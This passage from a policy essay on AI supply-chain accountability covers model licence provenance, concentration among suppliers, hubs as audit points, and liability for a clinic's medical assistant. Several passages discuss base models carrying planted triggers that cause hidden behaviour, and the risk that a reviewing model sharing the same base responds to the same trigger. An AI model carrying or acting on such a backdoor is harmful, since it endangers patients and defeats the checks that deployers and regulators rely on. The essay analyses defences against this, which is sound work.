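The one-step rule takes the least work and finds the licence breach, but its main weakness as the only rule is how it treats missing answers. Food investigators can fill a gap later, but in a model's chain a later licence declaration often hides the gap before anyone investigates. Jewitt and colleagues found that in 91,067 of their 232,270 chains, an item with no declared licence led to one with a definite licence.

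One popular model, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, has an Apache 2.0 label, and 1,656 applications on GitHub use it. Of the 21 training datasets listed on its page, nine have no licence and three have share-alike terms. Books3, a collection of 196,640 books from a pirate library, circulated under an MIT label until a Danish rights group forced its withdrawal in 2023. A developer keeping a one-step record, which covers only the immediate source, could have copied that label accurately and still recorded a false licence.

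A one-step rule for models would therefore need to require each party to copy "unknown" forward until someone finds the answer, which food law does not do. It would also need a penalty for leaving a record blank. *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI* (2026), a review of copyright policy documents, found that the documents spread duties along the chain without consistently specifying what happens when someone fails to perform one. It also found that none of them had an enforcement mechanism that reached deployers.

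### Could anyone do what smelters do?

Whether AI has a stage as narrow as smelting is partly an empirical question, and the best evidence so far is Cen and colleagues' map of the AI supply chain. Their software searched Google, month by month from November 2022, for deals and partnerships involving 36 large model providers. A language model then read more than 13,000 of the resulting documents and listed the dealings between organisations. The map covers about 9,700 organisations. When the researchers checked 50 entries by hand, 45 were fully correct, four had sources they could no longer check, and one listed an established relationship as proposed.

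They measured concentration among companies with established ties to one another, counting each relationship once for every month in which a document reported it.

| Part of the chain | Companies | Share of ties held by the top 10% | Equally connected companies that would give the same concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power and hardware | 740 | 85.5% | 18.4 |
| Models | 1,204 | 84.6% | 27.6 |
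| Data | 559 | 71.1% | 38.2 |

The last column is 1 divided by the sum of the squares of all the companies' shares. For models, the top tenth is about 120 companies, few enough for a regulator to audit. But data is the least concentrated part, and also the part where provenance is hardest to recover afterwards.

These figures count reported relationships, not sales, downloads or users. A partnership that produced one press release and no product may count as much as a major supply contract. Cen and colleagues expect that shares of revenue would look even more concentrated. But the search began with the large providers and used English-language pages, so it found many ties around those companies. The clinic's team would not appear, because a download from a hub isn't reported in the news. The map is good evidence that a regulator could reach much of the industry's publicised dealings through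 a hundred or so firms, but weak evidence that most models in use pass through them.

Model hubs look like the obvious smelters. Hugging Face ranks only ninth in the map by number of ties as a supplier or customer, with 140 to Google's 426, but the ranking leaves out the uploads and downloads that make a hub important. If a tool like modelDNA took two minutes to compare each model's weights with known base models, checking the roughly 1.1 million uploads of 2025 would take about 37,000 hours of computing, or a little over four machines running day and night for a year. A hub could also notice that a fine-tune has an Apache 2.0 label while its parent has a custom licence, and ask the publisher to explain. That check would probably have caught the clinic's licence breach on the day of the upload.

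A hub would have to choose which models its staff check in person. Only about 3% of the models on Hugging Face have more than 100 downloads, so the staff could ask closer questions about only those. Even then, they could not judge medical dosages, legal advice and engineering calculations alike.

Gorwa and Veale (2024), in *Moderating model marketplaces*, studied how Hugging Face, GitHub and Civitai, a hub for image models, deal with harmful uploads. They describe licences, access limits, automated moderation and open policy-making as important but limited tools, and they would like hubs to act as a "careful, fair, and proportionate regulatory access point". 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reports that after Civitai banned such models under pressure from payment processors, users uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face. A check at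 one hub does little unless other hubs make it too, and even then people can share files directly.

Smelter audits can also fail. Brown describes a 2021 Brazilian police investigation into gold mined illegally on Kayapó land. Some of that gold may have ended up in phones and tablets, even though their makers had supplier codes and audits. Apple said it had removed more than 150 smelters and refiners from its supply chain since 2009, which suggests that buyers can enforce standards at a control point and often need to.

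Some cloud hosts are better placed to check models than others. In the map, Together AI and Amazon are the model suppliers furthest upstream, and both sell access to models that other companies trained. Such a host chooses its catalogue and knows which file it runs, so it could require a record before listing a model. A host that only rents out computers may not know what its customers load onto them. The clinic's vendor uses its own servers, so no host would have checked its model.

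Base developers are the closest equivalent, because one search of their training data protects everyone who builds on the model. An audit could examine how a developer screened its text for planted triggers and whether it keeps a list of sources. But the audit would have missed the dosages, which the team added later. Popular datasets are a control point only for licences. In Jewitt and colleagues' sample, ImageNet-1K reaches 1,709 applications and the text collection The Pile reaches 2,139.

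Britain already has a legal framework for this idea. Reed and colleagues describe its regime for critical third parties, under which the Treasury can designate a supplier whose failure could threaten the stability of the financial system. The supplier must then assess itself every year, rehearse incidents and undergo an annual review. The regime deals with disruption rather than what went into a model, but a similar power could cover the developers of the most widely used base models. Reed and colleagues expect foreign governments to object when Britain applies such rules to their companies.

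Control points therefore suit questions with the same answer for every user, such as which model a file was derived from, what the parent model's licence forbids, and whether anyone has reported a fault. Someone else has to judge whether the model is good enough for a clinic.

### A combined rule

Most published proposals already mix the five rules. Brown, writing for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wants regulators to consider transparency, incentives, effectiveness and accountability when they assign duties. NTIA wants developers to pass on information about a system's intended uses and deployers to report its actual effects. The OECD's voluntary 2026 guidance applies its due diligence steps to AI and, according to OECD Watch's *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, covers suppliers of data and code as well as the companies that build and deploy systems.

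These proposals are right that several parties must act, but a duty that everyone shares is easy for each of them to neglect. Reed and colleagues give a clearer answer for AI agents. The regulated firm that uses the agent would remain primarily responsible, and its suppliers would share the duty. (Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, though the proposal would add to suppliers' duties.)

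In the clinic's chain, the vendor should be the primary party. It chose the model and the medical market, it can test the weights, and its customers know who it is. The clinic would keep the duties that depend on its own conduct, such as supervising the assistant and reporting faults. Everyone who publishes or sells a model in the course of business would keep a one-step record and pass on any entry marked "unknown". The vendor could rely on those records only after checking them, and it would still be responsible, much as an investment fund is when it relies on a broker's checks.

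| Fact | What the vendor may take from others | What it must check itself | If the answer is "unknown" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parent model | The name and hash in the team's record | Compare the weights with the named parent | Scan a database of base models, and choose another model if the history stays unclear |
| Ban on medical use | Nothing beyond the name of the parent | Read the parent's own licence | Ask the base developer, or choose another model |
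| Sources of the medical data | The team's list | Ask who checked the data, and look at a sample | Test the assistant's answers more widely |
| Correctness of the dosages | Nothing | Hire a pharmacist | Do not sell |
| Hidden behaviour | The base developer's account of its search for triggers | Confirm that the model descends from that base, and watch for warnings | Sell, but pay for any harm |

The last column departs most from current practice. In a high-risk use, the vendor could never avoid responsibility by answering "unknown", but the consequence would depend on whether a check could have found the answer. If a check could have found it, the vendor would have to run that check, and a regulator could fine the vendor for selling without it. If no check could have found it, as with the hidden behaviour, the vendor would break no rule by selling but would still have to compensate the patient.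 In ordinary uses, such as drafting invitations, the vendor could just state that the data is unknown.

This would remove a perverse incentive that Reed and colleagues identify: a firm that monitors its AI closely creates evidence against itself, while one that barely monitors it can plausibly claim ignorance.

The duty can also reach suppliers that aren't regulated directly. Britain's financial regulator requires firms that outsource services to make sure the provider reports important problems, cooperates with the regulator and gives access to its data and premises. Reed and colleagues report that outsourcing companies responded by offering special terms for financial customers. A base developer that wanted medical customers might offer them similar terms.

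After paying the patient, the vendor would want to recover money from whoever caused the fault. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (2026) proposes a system based on American law for cleaning up polluted sites, in which each contributor is liable for its share unless it can show otherwise. Under this system, a commercial fine-tuner could prove that its data was sound only if it had good records.

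The vendor should be careful about using another AI model for its checks, because a model descended from the clinic's base model might respond to the same trigger phrase. *Three Ceilings* (2026) argues that the model that reviews an answer should not share base weights, training data or a provider with the model that wrote it, and notes that the AI Act does not require this.

### Volunteers, secrets and suppliers out of reach

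The combined rule would be unfair if it made a student who uploads a weekend project answerable to patients. Like the Product Liability Directive, it should exempt people who publish models outside a business. The vendor would still need the facts, so volunteers who wanted companies to use their work would have a reason to fill in a short form, and the rest could ignore it. A vendor could still legally use a hobbyist's model in medicine if it did all the checking itself.

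Base developers will object that their sources are trade secrets, but a vendor rarely needs the full list, and cryptography may eventually let a developer prove a specific fact without disclosing it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true while revealing nothing else. *Position* (2026), a paper on copyright in training, suggests that auditors could use such proofs to check that a developer excluded restricted works without seeing the whole collection. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) discusses proofs that certify the statistical make-up of a dataset without revealing its examples, and *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers could prove they had applied a particular safety procedure.

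These methods can check only for what the verifier knows to look for. A developer could prove that a list of known poisoned documents was not in its data, but could not prove that nobody had planted a new kind of trigger. Until these methods are practical for large models, a developer could open its records to an auditor in confidence, as smelters do. The secrecy objection does not apply to disclosing the parent model. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) describes a test of whether one model descends from another that needs access to both models but reveals none of the training data.

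Foreign and anonymous suppliers are a smaller problem than they seem, because the rule does not depend on punishing them. A regulator can reach the vendor wherever the team lives, and the vendor does not need the uploader's name to identify the model's parent. *Training Leaves Traces* (2026) reports a weight comparison that separated fine-tuned, merged and compressed descendants from models trained independently or by distillation. It also cautions that its scores alone do not prove provenance, and that such tests may defeat developers' reasonable expectations of anonymity. A rule could limit that harm by requiring the vendor to identify the model but not the person. However, a statement about the sources of the medical data is worth little if nobody will stand behind it, and the vendor would have to treat those sources as "unknown".

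Withdrawal from small suppliers is the most serious of these practical objections, given what happened to Congolese miners and small banks. Brown warns that small companies selling directly to customers may lack the power, access or skill to deal with every risk. The British government, in an assessment of possible copyright rules quoted in *Governing Copyright Responsibly in the Era of Generative AI*, concedes that smaller firms will have fewer resources to determine whether the models they use comply. A €20,000 review costs a vendor €100 per clinic if it serves 200 clinics and €4,000 per clinic if it serves five.

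A check on a model can stay valid longer than a bank's check on a customer, who may turn to crime next month, because a file with a given hash never changes. If ten vendors use the same fine-tune, one pharmacist's review of its dosage advice could serve all of them at €2,000 each, as long as the reviewer is accountable and each vendor tests whatever its own instructions change. A regulator could publish accepted reviews by hash, and a health ministry might pay for reviews of promising models from small teams. Without an arrangement like this, vendors would probably buy from a few large companies even when a small team's data was better.

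### The case against the combined rule

A critic could accept everything about the dosages and still reject the rule because of the hidden behaviour. The vendor cannot find that behaviour, so making the vendor pay produces no information. It also raises the cost of selling to clinics and favours companies that train their own base models, hold all their own records and can absorb a large claim. Hopkins and colleagues compared remedies in a health-care chain under different market structures because a firm's position and power affect whether it can respond to harm at all. A rule that favours integrated companies would change the market structure of an industry in which Cen and colleagues already see concentration rising.

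Concentration also carries a safety risk. Suppose each base model has a 1% chance of containing a dangerous trigger. If clinics divide equally among ten unrelated models, the chance that at least one model is flawed is 1 − 0.99^10, or about 10%, but each flaw affects only a tenth of the clinics. If they all use one model, the chance of a flaw is 1%, but it affects every clinic. The expected number of affected clinics is the same, but a health service could cope more easily with a failure in a tenth of its clinics than in all of them. A large developer may search its data better than ten small ones, which would lower the 1%, though nobody has good figures for how much.

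This objection seems right about who should bear the cost of faults that nobody downstream could find, but it does not weaken the duty to make the checks that are possible. A legislature could keep that duty and compensate victims of undiscoverable faults from a fund, financed by everyone who sells high-risk systems and by the commercial developers of the underlying base models. The patient would be no worse off, and a small vendor would face a predictable levy instead of a ruinous claim. But vendors would argue after every accident that the fault was undiscoverable, and courts would have to decide how much searching had been enough, a question that strict liability avoids.

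The boundary of "high-risk" is the other weak point. If "unknown" is acceptable for a scheduling tool but not for a triage assistant, the vendor has a reason to market a product that sorts messages by urgency as a scheduling tool. A regulator could judge the product by its foreseeable use in clinics instead of its label, as product liability law does. That would catch the obvious evasions, but some honest vendors would learn only after an accident that their product was high-risk.
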